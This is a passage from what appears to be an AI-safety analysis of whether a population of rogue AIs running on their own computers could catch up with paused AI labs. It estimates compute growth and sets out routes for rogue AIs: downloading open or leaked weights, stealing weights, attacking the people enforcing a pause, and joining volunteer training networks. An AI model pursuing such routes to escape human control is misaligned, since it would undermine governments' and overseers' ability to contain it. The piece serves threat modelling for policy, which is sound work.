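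Ngo and Greenblatt can both be right, because restricting a population of rogue AIs is easier than eliminating it. To prevent break-even, governments only have to keep *g* × *r* at or below 1. A pause would probably slow published research as well. If efficiency then grew 1.5-fold a year, governments would only need to take away a third of the population's usable computers each year. Some rogue AIs would survive and keep running old downloads, but they couldn't train anything better.

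Ngo's "easily" is harder to defend. Another commenter in the thread knew of no law against autonomous AIs as such, and said that shutting them all down would require dozens of countries to cooperate, or cyber operations inside those countries. The commenter thought there was about a 60% chance that people would respond that cautiously. Wijk added that some countries might control GPUs less tightly, perhaps to attract researchers who disliked the rules elsewhere. A pause at the leading labs requires far fewer companies and governments to cooperate. But governments frightened enough to agree on a pause would probably also be willing to hunt for rogue AIs.

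The length of the pause matters a great deal. On average, the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones by the equivalent of about 3.4 times the effective compute. A population that would need 100 times more effective compute to match the best downloadable model would therefore need about 340 times more to match the labs' best models. The table shows how long it would take to match the labs' paused models.

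| Efficiency gain per year | Population's compute | Years to match the paused labs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | doubles yearly | 3.3 |
| 3 times | stays flat | 5.3 |
| 1.5 times | stays flat | 14.4 |

During a one- or two-year pause, a population like this would have almost no chance of overtaking the labs by training its own model. Greenblatt's 20% estimate seems too high for a short pause if self-training is the only danger, though rogue AIs could also disrupt a pause by stealing weights or attacking the people enforcing it. The estimate is more plausible for a ten-year pause.

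These figures assume that the pause also covers the makers of open-weight models. A pause by the closed labs alone wouldn't stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing weights. If they kept up their usual pace, their models would match the paused ones in roughly four to six months, and rogue AIs could catch up with the labs just by downloading them. Progress might slow as the gap closed, because the open developers would run out of stronger models to distil. But such a pause would still help rogue AIs more than any training run they could manage themselves. Segerie pointed out in 2024 that governments were nowhere near stopping open-source development, and that is still true.

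### Leaks and volunteer models

Companies that stop publishing weights still have them on their servers, where someone could steal or leak them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. A company that used to give its weights away may have had little reason to learn how to protect them. If it licensed a private model to many hosting companies, the weights could leak from any of them too.

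After open releases stop, the best downloadable model stays the same unless a closed model leaks. A leaked model with *k* times the effective compute of the best download adds ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years to the wait before self-training breaks even. For a typical closed model, that is about 1.1 years at *g* = 3. One such leak a year would therefore be enough to keep a population with a fixed number of computers from ever breaking even, although the population would become more capable each time by switching to the leaked model.

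Public and volunteer projects could also fill the gap. Marin, the open research project, is training a model with about an eighth of K3's estimated compute. If Marin could use the same amount of compute for a new run each time methods improved, it would match K3's pretraining in 1.9 years at *g* = 3. Covenant's volunteers, with about a fortieth of K3's estimated compute, would need 3.4 years. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

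A rogue population with a hundredth of K3's compute would need 4.2 years, so it would finish after Marin and Covenant's volunteers. It could download their models instead of training its own. Published data and code would also save it some of the hardest preparation. If a volunteer network let anyone join, as Covenant's did, the population could contribute some of its machines and download the resulting model.

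Governments could ban these projects along with the commercial releases. That would remove most of the free alternatives, but governments would have to police universities and hobbyists as well as a few large companies. Self-training would become attractive only if governments stopped everyone else from publishing a better model but failed to stop the rogue AIs from running thousands of computers for years.
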